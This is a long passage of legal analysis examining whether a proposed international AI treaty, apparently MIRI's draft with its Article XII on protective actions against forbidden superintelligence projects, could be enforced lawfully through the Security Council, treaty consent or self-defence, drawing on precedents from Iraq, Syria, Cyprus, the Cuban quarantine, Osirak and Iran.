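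Such a finding does not by itself permit an attack. In its resolutions on North Korea, for example, the Council tells states to inspect suspect cargo but does not authorise strikes. It condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in resolution 487.

Treaty bodies can report violations to the Security Council. The IAEA's board reported Iran in February 2006, which led to the Council's first resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme later that year. The board referred Iran again in September 2026. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council refers particularly serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, with its information and conclusions. MIRI's drafters borrowed this procedure, and recommendations by their own council "may be similarly escalated", according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. A referral gives the Security Council an expert record but does not oblige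 it to act.

### Disarming Iraq

Iraq is the fullest example of the Council using these powers to disarm a state. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, resolution 678 gave states helping Kuwait the authority to use all necessary means to drive Iraq out and "to restore international peace and security in the area". Once they had driven Iraq out, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

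Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It had 15 days to declare what it held. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely export its oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

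Over the next seven years, the inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's arsenal and dismantled the nuclear programme that had grown after Osirak. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them and in 1998 stopped cooperating altogether. That December, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox, without a new resolution authorising force. UN inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

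### The revival argument

The legal basis for Desert Fox was the claim that Iraq's breaches had revived the authority to use force that the Council gave in 1990. Lord Goldsmith (2003), in *The Attorney-General’s advice of 7 March*, explained this argument to the British prime minister, Tony Blair, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. It has three steps:

1. Resolution 678 authorised force, both to free Kuwait and to restore peace in the area.
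2. Resolution 687 suspended that authority in return for Iraq's disarmament, but did not end it.
3. A breach serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire brings the authority back.

The UN's legal counsel had accepted a version of the argument in 1992, and Britain had relied on it to justify air strikes in January 1993, days after the Council condemned specific Iraqi violations.

Britain and the United States disagreed, however, about who could decide that a breach was serious enough. Britain held that only the Council could, because it had set the conditions. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact, which any state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that shared the American view. That view would have let one state restart a war on its own reading of the evidence, more than a decade after the Council had authorised force for a different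 purpose.

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. The resolution allowed inspectors to enter any site, including presidential sites, interview officials in private, and destroy banned items. Any failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment", and the Council would meet "to consider the situation". The resolution also recalled the Council's earlier warnings of "serious consequences", a phrase that many governments understood to include force.

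The text did not settle whether an attack would need another vote. The United States had at first wanted the Council to authorise force in advance, while France and Russia had wanted to require a further decision. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) records how members explained their votes. The American ambassador said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", but that it did not stop any state from enforcing UN resolutions if the Council failed to act. Mexico's ambassador said that force needed the Council's prior and explicit authorisation. Syria voted in favour after being assured that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to strike Iraq.

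Goldsmith saw arguments for and against going to war without a second resolution. The Council had already decided that any failure to cooperate would be a material breach, and it had promised only to "consider" the matter, not to decide it. But if no further decision was needed, the meeting would be a formality, and war could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it. He advised that a second resolution was the safest course, and that without one there was still a "reasonable case" for war, although a court might well reject it.

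Six days later, Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the official British investigation, found that the armed forces and the civil service had meanwhile asked him for a clear answer. His conclusion still depended on Iraq having failed to comply, and on 15 March Blair's office confirmed the prime minister's "unequivocal view" that it had. Britain had always held that the Council must judge a breach, but in practice its own prime minister made the final judgement. Goldsmith's answer was that the Council had already decided what would count as a breach, so only the facts remained to be established.

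Two British barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, concluded that an attack without a new resolution would be illegal, according to MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003). Goldsmith himself acknowledged that few academic lawyers accepted the revival argument. The wording of resolution 687 also counts against the revival argument. In the final paragraph, the Council decided "to take such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution, which suggests that it meant to keep control of enforcement.

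The critics have the stronger case. The phrase about restoring peace in the area gives the revival argument some support, but the argument turns permission to liberate Kuwait into lasting permission to invade Iraq, which the Council would not have given in 2003. France had threatened a veto, and Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Iraq Inquiry, said that by 12 March there was no chance of even a majority for a second resolution. He said that Britain undermined the Council's authority while claiming to uphold it.

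The Iraq Inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal. But its *Conclusions* found that war was not a last resort, since inspectors were reporting better cooperation and diplomatic options remained. The weapons the invasion was meant to remove turned out not to exist.

The trouble arose partly because resolution 678 had no expiry date. Ending the authorisation would have required another resolution, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. Any future resolution authorising force against a prohibited technology should therefore expire unless the Council renews it, and should name the body that certifies a breach.

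### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack in a suburb of Damascus killed more than 800 people, by the British government's count. The United States threatened to bomb Syria but instead agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 September the convention's executive council set a timetable for destroying the weapons, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed it that evening in resolution 2118.

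The resolution bound Syria to give up its chemical weapons and admit inspectors to any site, and stated that the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. But members again disagreed about what they had adopted. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) reports that John Kerry, the American secretary of state, told the Council that non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. His Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that the resolution did not allow coercive measures and that any violation must be "100 per cent proven". The resolution was clearer than 1441 on this point, because the Council had promised to impose measures later. It would need another vote to do so, and Russia could veto it.

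The plan worked well at first. By June 2014, ships had carried away all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. No air strike on a weapons programme has removed as much, although the threat of air strikes probably helped persuade Syria and Russia to accept the deal. However, Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the attacks, so the Council never imposed the measures it had promised.

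In April 2017 the United States bombed the Shayrat airbase without Council authorisation, in response to an attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun that killed about 80 people. A year later, an attack on Douma killed up to 75. Russia vetoed a resolution to set up an investigation, and within days the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian chemical weapons sites, again without Council authorisation.

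Britain was the only one of the three to publish a full legal argument. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) claims a right of humanitarian intervention under three conditions. Convincing and generally accepted evidence must show extreme, large-scale suffering that needs urgent relief. Force must be the only practicable way to save lives, and it must be limited to the minimum needed to relieve the suffering. The government argued that Syria was likely to use chemical weapons again, that Russia had blocked the Council, and that diplomacy, sanctions and the 2017 strike had failed to stop the attacks.

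Akande (2018) rejected the claim in *The Legality of the UK's Air Strikes on the Assad Government*, an opinion for the deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party. A right outside the Charter would have to rest on what states generally do and accept as law. Only a few governments, including Belgium and Denmark, recognise a right of humanitarian intervention, and the Group of 77, a bloc of about 130 developing countries, rejected it in 2000. Even wide acceptance might not be enough, because the Charter's ban on force overrides ordinary rules of customary law. Akande also doubted that the strikes met Britain's own conditions, because they came before international inspectors had reached Douma.

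Akande's argument is much stronger under current law. Even if the British argument were accepted, it would be of little use against a prohibited AI project. It requires extreme suffering that is already happening, and an ASI project might harm nobody until it was too late to stop. A government would have to rely on a forecast of suffering instead of evidence of it, and would then be arguing for preventive force.

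### The veto

A Council decision to impose sanctions or authorise force needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself.

Goldsmith considered whether states may ignore an unreasonable veto and found no legal basis for doing so. Such an exception would let the states whose resolution was vetoed decide whether the veto should count.

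Akande suggested the General Assembly as another way around a blocked Council. Under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Council from acting. But it can only recommend them, and lawyers dispute whether its recommendation can make otherwise illegal force lawful. The resolution also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A secret training run would more naturally count as a threat to the peace, and on that wording the Assembly could recommend sanctions but not an attack.

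### Would the Council enforce an AI agreement?

Scher and colleagues envisage a coalition led by the United States and China. They believe it could bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their projects. The United States and China hold two of the five Security Council vetoes, and Britain, France and Russia hold the others.

The Council would be most useful against a country with no veto and no powerful protector. If the United States and China jointly proposed action against such a country, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Resolution 2118, on Syria's chemical weapons, passed unanimously after the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan. A joint American and Chinese proposal would have a similar advantage, and might secure sanctions or compulsory inspections even if other members were unwilling to authorise force.

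A project in Britain, France or Russia, or in a country that one of them protects, would be much harder to stop through the Security Council. Russia shielded Syria even after Syria had broken a disarmament plan Russia had helped to design. The November version of the draft adds to the problem by initially giving those three countries no seat on the treaty's own council, even though any of them could veto enforcement at the Security Council. Scher and colleagues expect to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. A Security Council veto is a good reason to admit a state early, even if it has few AI chips.

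If the United States or China violated the treaty, it could block action against itself by using its veto in the Security Council or by withholding consensus in the treaty's own council. Most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries, so both bodies would be weakest against the most likely sources of a dangerous project. The veto would also protect a permanent member that used force itself. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre under Article XII, for example, it could block any Security Council resolution that condemned the attack or ordered it to stop.

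The Security Council may also act too slowly. It took 37 days after the attack near Damascus to adopt Resolution 2118, although the evidence of mass killing was public and the United States was threatening to strike. Even if the treaty's inspectors found an illegal training run within days, the run might well finish before the Council agreed on a text.

The Council could avoid this delay by authorising force in advance, when the agreement took effect, on condition that the treaty body later certified a serious breach. But in 2002 France and Russia would not give the United States advance authority to use force against Iraq, which had already invaded a neighbour and defied the Council for years. They would have even less reason to grant it against a state not yet identified, and after Iraq they would probably want a vote on each case. Advance authority for inspections, chip embargoes and asset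 freezes is more realistic, because a mistaken embargo is easier to reverse than a mistaken air strike.

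## Can a treaty let its members use force without the Security Council?

A single permanent member can veto a Security Council decision to authorise force, so lawyers have asked whether a treaty could give another body the power to authorise it. Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, sets out such a scheme for a future treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He argues that nuclear powers could not safely disarm if one permanent member could protect a violator. His treaty would therefore "contract around" the Council by creating a body with no veto, which could approve a military strike on a violator by a supermajority vote. He calls the scheme's legality a close case but concludes that it could be lawful.

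Article XII of the MIRI draft goes further, since one member may attack without any vote and the target may be a state that never joined. Both proposals depend on an argument from consent:

1. A state may consent to foreign military force on its own territory.
2. It may give that consent in advance, by treaty.
3. Force to which the target state has validly consented does not breach the UN Charter.

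If all three premises hold, the members of an AI agreement could authorise protective actions against one another without asking the Council.

### Consent, now and in advance

The first premise, that a genuine invitation can make foreign troops lawful, is settled law. In 1964 British troops put down an army mutiny in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, at the president's request, and the UN hardly discussed it. Wippman, in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, contrasts such cases with the Soviet invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, where other governments thought the invitations were fake or forced. Even those governments accepted the principle.

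Governments usually invite foreign troops in to help them. A disarmament treaty with a clause on force would instead let foreign troops attack a government that had joined it. Koplow admits that consent to this can seem almost incoherent, because a government that agrees to a strike has no reason to resist it. The idea makes sense only because a government may sign the treaty and then, years later, it or its successor may change its mind. If a private firm were training a forbidden model against its government's wishes, the government could ask for help, but if the government ran the project, an attacker would have to rely on the consent given earlier in the treaty.

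Koplow argues that states can bind themselves this far by listing what they already give up by agreement. They permanently cede territory and admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites. Liechtenstein leaves much of its diplomacy to Switzerland, and East Germany agreed in 1990 to become part of West Germany. These examples don't fully support his argument, because none involves a foreign army overriding the refusal of the government in power. A merger or a transfer of land is finished once the parties carry it out, and a state that regrets admitting inspectors can shut them out and face the consequences.

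Such a refusal normally has legal effect. Wippman writes that foreign forces must leave when an effective government withdraws its consent. The International Court of Justice took the same approach in 2005, holding that Congo had needed no particular formality to withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops. In May 1967 Egypt told UN peacekeepers to leave. Ten years earlier, the UN secretary-general had recorded an understanding with Egypt that the force would stay until it had finished its task. His successor still concluded that he had no legal choice but to withdraw it, and war between Egypt and Israel broke out within weeks of Egypt's demand.

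Critics of the secretary-general's decision pointed out that a state able to cancel at will can use an agreement to buy time until it is ready to fight. As a compromise, Wippman suggests requiring the state to give reasonable notice. The MIRI draft's 12-month notice period could meet that requirement, leaving a member open to protective action for a year after it announces that it is leaving. This is the best argument for advance consent among members. But Wippman had in mind peacekeepers who entered with the host's agreement, and bombing a government that objects is a much greater intrusion.

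Advance consent is more persuasive when the people refusing intervention have no right to speak for the state. Tom Farer, an American international lawyer, imagined a treaty under which a group of Caribbean democracies and some NATO members would reverse any coup against an elected government in the group. If the members could not reach the ousted officials, they could act on a two-thirds vote. Farer thought this would be lawful. Wippman agrees, at least while the plotters have not consolidated their control or other states still recognise the old government. A forbidden AI project would rarely fit this pattern, because the government refusing the strike would normally be the recognised one, and possibly the one that signed the treaty.

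### Article 103 and peremptory norms

Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other treaty, including a later one. Koplow raises the possibility that states could agree to put a new treaty first, but he prefers to argue that the new treaty would not conflict with the Charter. Article 2(4) bans force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and in his view force that the state has consented to is not against either. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the third premise depend on the second. Once a government has validly withdrawn its consent, the treaty does conflict with the Charter, and the Charter prevails.

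Article 103 also weakens the promise in Article XII not to impose sanctions on a member for a measured protective action. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against that member, the others would have to impose them anyway.

A second obstacle is that the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, such as the ban on slavery or genocide. Wippman's 1995 article *Treaty-Based Intervention*, which Koplow quotes, called the exact content of these norms unclear but said that "at a minimum" the Charter's ban on force is widely accepted as one. The UN's International Law Commission was more cautious in 2022, when its list of examples named the prohibition of aggression, which is narrower than the ban on all force. Bombing another country's territory is a textbook case of aggression,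 though seizing one shipment of chips might not qualify.

Lawyers explain the effect of consent in two ways. On one account, consent is an agreement that suspends the ban on intervention, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that nobody can suspend. On the other, the ban covers only intervention against a state's will, so invited troops never break it. Wippman finds the second account more plausible, and it fits the general acceptance of intervention by invitation. It helps the defenders of Article XII only if the state still consents when the force arrives.

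Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded is void as a whole, and removing the offending clause cannot save it. Read literally, this means that if Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty conflicted with such a norm, the training limits and chip inspections would be void too. The MIRI drafters write on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website that they expect different treaties to cover different parts of their draft. Putting protective actions in a separate treaty would protect the rest.

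### Members, outsiders and states that have left

Article XII exposes members, states that never joined and former members to the same protective actions, but their legal positions differ.

A member has at least consented once, but that consent must have been free. Rasmussen explains in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* that a coerced treaty is void. This rule covers treaties obtained by threatening unlawful force, not by political or economic pressure, though Wippman's 1995 article warned that the line is hard to draw. The MIRI draft is vulnerable on this point because Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. A government that joined because it feared air strikes could later argue that its consent was never valid. The coalition's legal position would be safer if it relied on trade restrictions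 to bring reluctant states in.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-member without its consent, so a state that never joins keeps the full protection of Article 2(4) however many others sign. Koplow accepts this limit. His new body could act only against states that had joined, and holdouts would remain a problem for the Security Council. The MIRI drafters take a different view. A note on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website compares the danger of a non-signatory creating a single ASI to a mass thermonuclear exchange and adds that it "must be treated accordingly". Even if they are right about the danger, the non-signatory has not consented, so an attacker would still need the Council's authority, a valid claim of self-defence or an invitation from the host government. Members could, however, lawfully refuse to sell chips to non-members, as the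 MIRI draft already provides.

The law is less clear for a former member. Leaving a treaty normally ends a state's obligations under it, but the Vienna Convention allows the treaty to provide otherwise. Article XV does so, and a state that joined would have agreed in writing that protective actions could continue after it left. An attacker could therefore argue that the former member had consented, which it could not argue about a state that never joined. But formal withdrawal is about the clearest way for a government to revoke its consent. If consent survived withdrawal, no later government could recover the protection its predecessor gave up.

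The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the NPT. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent, but it does not support their argument, because the Council used its own powers under the UN Charter. Those powers apply to North Korea as a UN member, whether or not it belongs to the NPT.

### Cyprus, 1974

The nearest precedent for a treaty that lets one member act alone is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee between Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and Britain. Britain made the treaty a condition of Cyprus's independence. It protected the new constitution and ruled out both union with Greece and partition. If anyone broke the treaty, the three outside powers had to consult. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to "take action" with the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements of 1960.

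On 15 July 1974, officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey asked Britain to intervene jointly, Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Turkey's main legal argument was the Treaty of Guarantee, according to Kareklas (2022) in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*. The coup collapsed three days after the landing, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain.

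Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. Cyprus had argued since the 1960s that it did not, and that the Charter would override the treaty if it did. Turkey's defenders reply that a state needs no special right to make a diplomatic protest, so the clause must have meant something more. The Security Council never ruled on the treaty. On the day of the landing it demanded an end to foreign military intervention, and in August it recorded its formal disapproval of Turkey's unilateral military actions.

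If advance consent can ever justify force, Turkey's claim was strongest in the first three days, when the people resisting had just seized power illegally, as in Farer's example. By August the coup regime had gone and Makarios's constitutional successor was in office, so Turkey could no longer claim to be removing usurpers. Article XII mentions force explicitly, which would prevent the argument about the word "action". But its limits on aims closely resemble the "sole aim" clause, and Turkey decided for itself when it had achieved its aim. Under Article XII, an attacking state could do much the same until the council reviewed its conduct.

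### The African Union and Article 53

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act is a much clearer case of advance consent. African leaders adopted the Act in 2000, six years after the genocide in Rwanda. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The assembly of heads of state decides whether to intervene, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. Individual members gain no such right. Kunig's *Intervention, Prohibition of* even lists Article 4 among the regional provisions that expressly state the ban on intervention.

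The Union has never used this power against an unwilling government, though it came close in Burundi. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 to protect civilians there, and said it would recommend using Article 4(h) if the government refused the troops. President Pierre Nkurunziza replied that Burundians would fight them. The following month, the heads of state decided not to send the force without Burundi's agreement, even though Burundi had consented in advance to a clause explicitly allowing intervention.

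Article 53 of the Charter also bars regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Governments have not always insisted on this rule. In August 1990 five West African states sent several thousand troops into Liberia's civil war under the regional organisation ECOWAS, without the Council's approval. The Council praised them five months later. On the conventional view authorisation must come before the action, so Wippman interprets the praise as a sign that the Council regarded the operation as peacekeeping by consent. He doubts that the consent was sufficient, since Liberia's president by then led only one of several warring factions.

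States were less forgiving in 1983, when the United States invaded Grenada and cited the authorisation of a small Caribbean organisation. A large majority of the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion. States probably treated Liberia differently more because they sympathised with the aim there than because of any legal distinction, which makes it hard for a future attacker to rely on the Liberian case. A treaty body for AI would also be global, so it could not easily claim even the limited role that the Charter gives regional organisations.

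### The Cuban quarantine, 1962

In October 1962, after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States needed a way to use force without the Security Council authorization that Article 53 requires. On 23 October the Organization of American States (OAS) recommended that its members take all necessary measures, including armed force, to stop further deliveries. The next day the US Navy began to intercept ships carrying weapons to the island. President Kennedy called this a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

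The State Department's lawyers chose to defend the quarantine as a regional organisation's response to a regional threat rather than as self-defence. They gave two reasons why Article 53 did not prohibit it. First, the OAS had only recommended force, and in their view "enforcement action" meant measures that members were obliged to take. Second, they said, the Security Council had in effect authorised the quarantine by discussing the crisis without voting to condemn the American action.

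Neither reason is convincing. The quarantine coerced Cuba and the Soviet Union whether or not the OAS had made it compulsory for its own members, and if recommendations fell outside Article 53, a regional body could start a war simply by recommending one. The argument from silence is weaker still, because the United States could have vetoed any Council resolution against the quarantine. Many of the ships were also Soviet, and the Soviet Union had never joined the OAS. Koplow notes that Quincy Wright, an American international lawyer, wrote in 1963 that no general rule limited a state's armaments or stopped it from acquiring offensive weapons in secret. On that view, Cuba had broken no rule by accepting the missiles.

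The quarantine probably helped to end the crisis without a war, and Latin American governments supported it almost unanimously. This makes it an attractive model for an AI agreement, particularly as the MIRI council would also "recommend" protective actions. Members of such an agreement would at least have accepted a limit that Cuba had not, but the American argument would still fail against a state that never joined.

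### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The first proposal for punishment without a veto came in June 1946, a year after the Charter. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

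Baruch had added the punishments to an earlier American plan, which aimed only to give other countries enough warning of a violation. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official who had overseen that plan, thought the addition would only drive the Soviet Union away. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, regardless of the voting rules.

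The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs first and set up controls later, whereas Baruch would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. It also defended the veto, since the United States and its allies could outvote it in most UN bodies. In December 1946 the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

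The veto was only one cause of the failure. Stalin already had a bomb programme and would probably have refused foreign control of his atomic industry anyway. But the Soviet objection is a serious problem for Koplow's view that great powers will insist on enforcement without a veto before they disarm. They may want such enforcement against their rivals but refuse to be subject to it. The MIRI draft's 15-member council, which has no veto, resembles Baruch's proposal and may meet the same resistance.

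### Designs that could be lawful

The safest design would leave the decision on force with the Security Council and make a veto harder to use. The treaty body would certify a serious breach, and permanent members that had joined the treaty would promise not to veto a response. A veto would still be valid under the Charter, but a state that had made this promise would be openly breaking the treaty by casting one. Since 2015, France and Mexico have promoted a similar pledge not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. More than 100 states support it, but the United States, Russia and China do not.

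The Council itself can also limit the veto. Its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal said that earlier sanctions would return automatically if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections, but it covered only sanctions, not force.

Another lawful design would rely on the host government's consent when force is needed. Members could promise to close private ASI projects on their territory and to request help if they could not do so alone. The treaty could settle in advance who would come, under whose command, and when they would leave. This would be useful against a company or a criminal group, but not against a project the government itself was running.

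A treaty could also follow Koplow and let a collective body authorise force, but only against members. Such a treaty would have the best chance of being lawful if it named the facilities that others could attack, required a vote before any strike, and ended a state's consent when its notice period expired. Even then, its legality would be doubtful if the target government objected. The drafters could avoid the conflict with the Charter by adding a clause, like the one in the North Atlantic Treaty, stating that Article XII does not affect members' Charter obligations. The article would then give members no new right to attack, but its safeguards against misuse would still apply to any force that was lawful on other grounds.

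The most promising option is for states to build enforcement into the hardware while they still consent to it. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows for chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them. Scher and colleagues also suggest locks that would stop a chip working unless several countries kept renewing its licence, and kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Either country could use its switch alone, whereas an order from the November version's council would need the consent of both. Disabling a chip in a way that its owner's government had accepted would probably not count as a use of force, and a government that changed its mind could not easily undo it.

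Both governments would have to accept that a rival could disable their data centres during an unrelated crisis. The switches would also not affect chips that a state had hidden or built without them, which are the ones a government planning to cheat would use.

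## Does building a forbidden technology give other states a right to strike?

A treaty cannot give its members a dependable right to bomb a government that objects, so Article XII needs another legal basis, and MIRI's drafters chose self-defence. A state acting in self-defence needs neither the target's consent nor a Security Council vote, although Article 51 of the Charter obliges it to report to the Council immediately. But self-defence requires an armed attack, and no international court has treated building a dangerous technology as one.

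### What counts as an armed attack

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. A state can also commit an armed attack indirectly, by sending armed bands whose violence is as serious as an attack by regular troops, or through "substantial involvement" in such violence. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, arming a group or giving it logistical support is not enough.

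The Court was equally strict in 2003, when it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States had attacked the platforms after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged one of its warships. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for an armed attack. It added that there was no evidence that Iran's alleged minelaying was aimed specifically at the United States.

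A year later, in an advisory opinion on Israel's barrier in the West Bank, the Court described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. Some governments reject that limit. The United States, for instance, relied on self-defence when it attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in 2001. The dispute matters for AI because private companies do most advanced development.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court also declined to accept that possession alone is an illegal threat of force. If possessing a finished bomb is not an illegal threat, possessing a partly built one can hardly be an armed attack, even if building it breaks a treaty.

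### The *Caroline* formula

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means a state must wait until it is attacked. The United States and a number of other governments believe that an older customary right to act slightly earlier survived the Charter, and they usually trace that right to a dispute over a ship, the Caroline.

In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American vessel carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle in 1842 and claimed the raid had met it. Governments still quote Webster's words as the test for anticipatory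 self-defence. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, thinks the case concerned the plea of necessity, and it notes in a commentary that the law on force was then quite different. There was no general ban on war in 1837, so the *Caroline* letters are an awkward guide to the exceptions to today's ban.

Attacking a fleet sailing towards its target would be anticipatory self-defence, whereas bombing a shipyard where an enemy might build one would be preventive force. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), a critique by a lawyer who used to help draft American letters to the Security Council, argues that the US government has endorsed anticipatory self-defence but never preventive force. Even in 2003, the government defended the invasion of Iraq by claiming that earlier Council resolutions allowed it.

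The International Court of Justice has avoided ruling on anticipatory self-defence. It came closest in 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, when it said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits. The Court added that a state with such concerns can go to the Security Council.

### The last window of opportunity

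Webster measured imminence in time, but some lawyers would measure it by how many chances to act the defender has left. On this view, an attack is imminent once the attacker has the means, has committed itself to attacking, and the defender will soon lose its chance to stop it. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, endorsed a version of this view in 2017. The approach addresses a real problem, because a defender may get no useful warning of a cyberattack or a nuclear missile.

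Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, took the idea further in an April 2026 memorandum defending that year's war against Iran (reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026). He argues in a footnote that the "last effective opportunity" to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had the weapon. He would judge imminence partly by the weapon's destructive power, the hostile state's record and the chance of stopping an attack later. For this he cites a 2012 article by Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, although Bethlehem was writing about attacks by armed groups.

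Rubinstein's version weakens the second condition, a commitment to attack, by accepting decades of threats and hostile acts instead. These are relevant evidence, but a government can threaten its enemy for decades without deciding to start a nuclear war. A closing window limits when a defender can act, but it doesn't show that the other side will attack. The window may be closing only because the target has ordered better air defences or is moving its centrifuges underground.

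Not every window for a strike is a chance to prevent an attack. *An Unserious Justification* notes reports that the timing of the February 2026 strikes depended on an opportunity to kill Iran's supreme leader. That opportunity was fleeting, but it gave little indication of whether Iran was about to attack anyone.

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, was open to treating Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran as lawful anticipatory self-defence. But before the February 2026 war began, he and two colleagues concluded that no similar justification existed, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). The earlier bombing had set Iran's programme back, so the same argument was harder to make again.

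### From condemnation to silence: Osirak and Al Kibar

Israel defended its 1981 raid on Osirak before the Security Council as self-defence against a future nuclear attack. The Council unanimously rejected the claim in resolution 487, strongly condemning the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and stating that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain's delegate applied Webster's test and found no instant or overwhelming necessity.

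The United States voted for the resolution and explained its vote in two ways. In one statement, quoted in both Just Security critiques of the 2026 war, it cited the lack of evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and added that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not a sufficient basis for force. In the Council, however, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On that narrower reasoning, a state that had exhausted them might have a case for striking.

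Resolution 487 remains the strongest precedent against Article XII's legal theory. Israel believed it was destroying a future threat to its existence, was attacking a hostile state, and struck before the reactor started, when bombing was safest for the people nearby. The Council still condemned the strike, but it imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking the law.

When Israel bombed Syria's hidden reactor in 2007, hardly anyone objected and the Security Council did nothing. This silence does not show that the law changed, because custom depends on what states accept as law, and Israel offered no legal argument at the time for them to accept. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor. The silence does suggest that an attacker can expect less political trouble when the target is secret and the victim would rather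 not discuss it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States told the Security Council that its June 2025 strikes on Iran were collective self-defence, meaning force used to help another state under attack, in this case Israel. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and India, condemned the strikes on Iran as illegal. Most international lawyers who responded were also critical.

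*The International Community at a Crossroads* defends the Israeli operation as a response to an armed attack already under way, arguing that Iran had been substantially involved in attacks on Israel by Hamas, Hezbollah and other armed groups since October 2023. This defense does not rely on an Iranian nuclear attack being imminent. It is a better argument than prevention because it relies on violence that had already happened, but it needs proof that Iran did more than fund and arm those groups.

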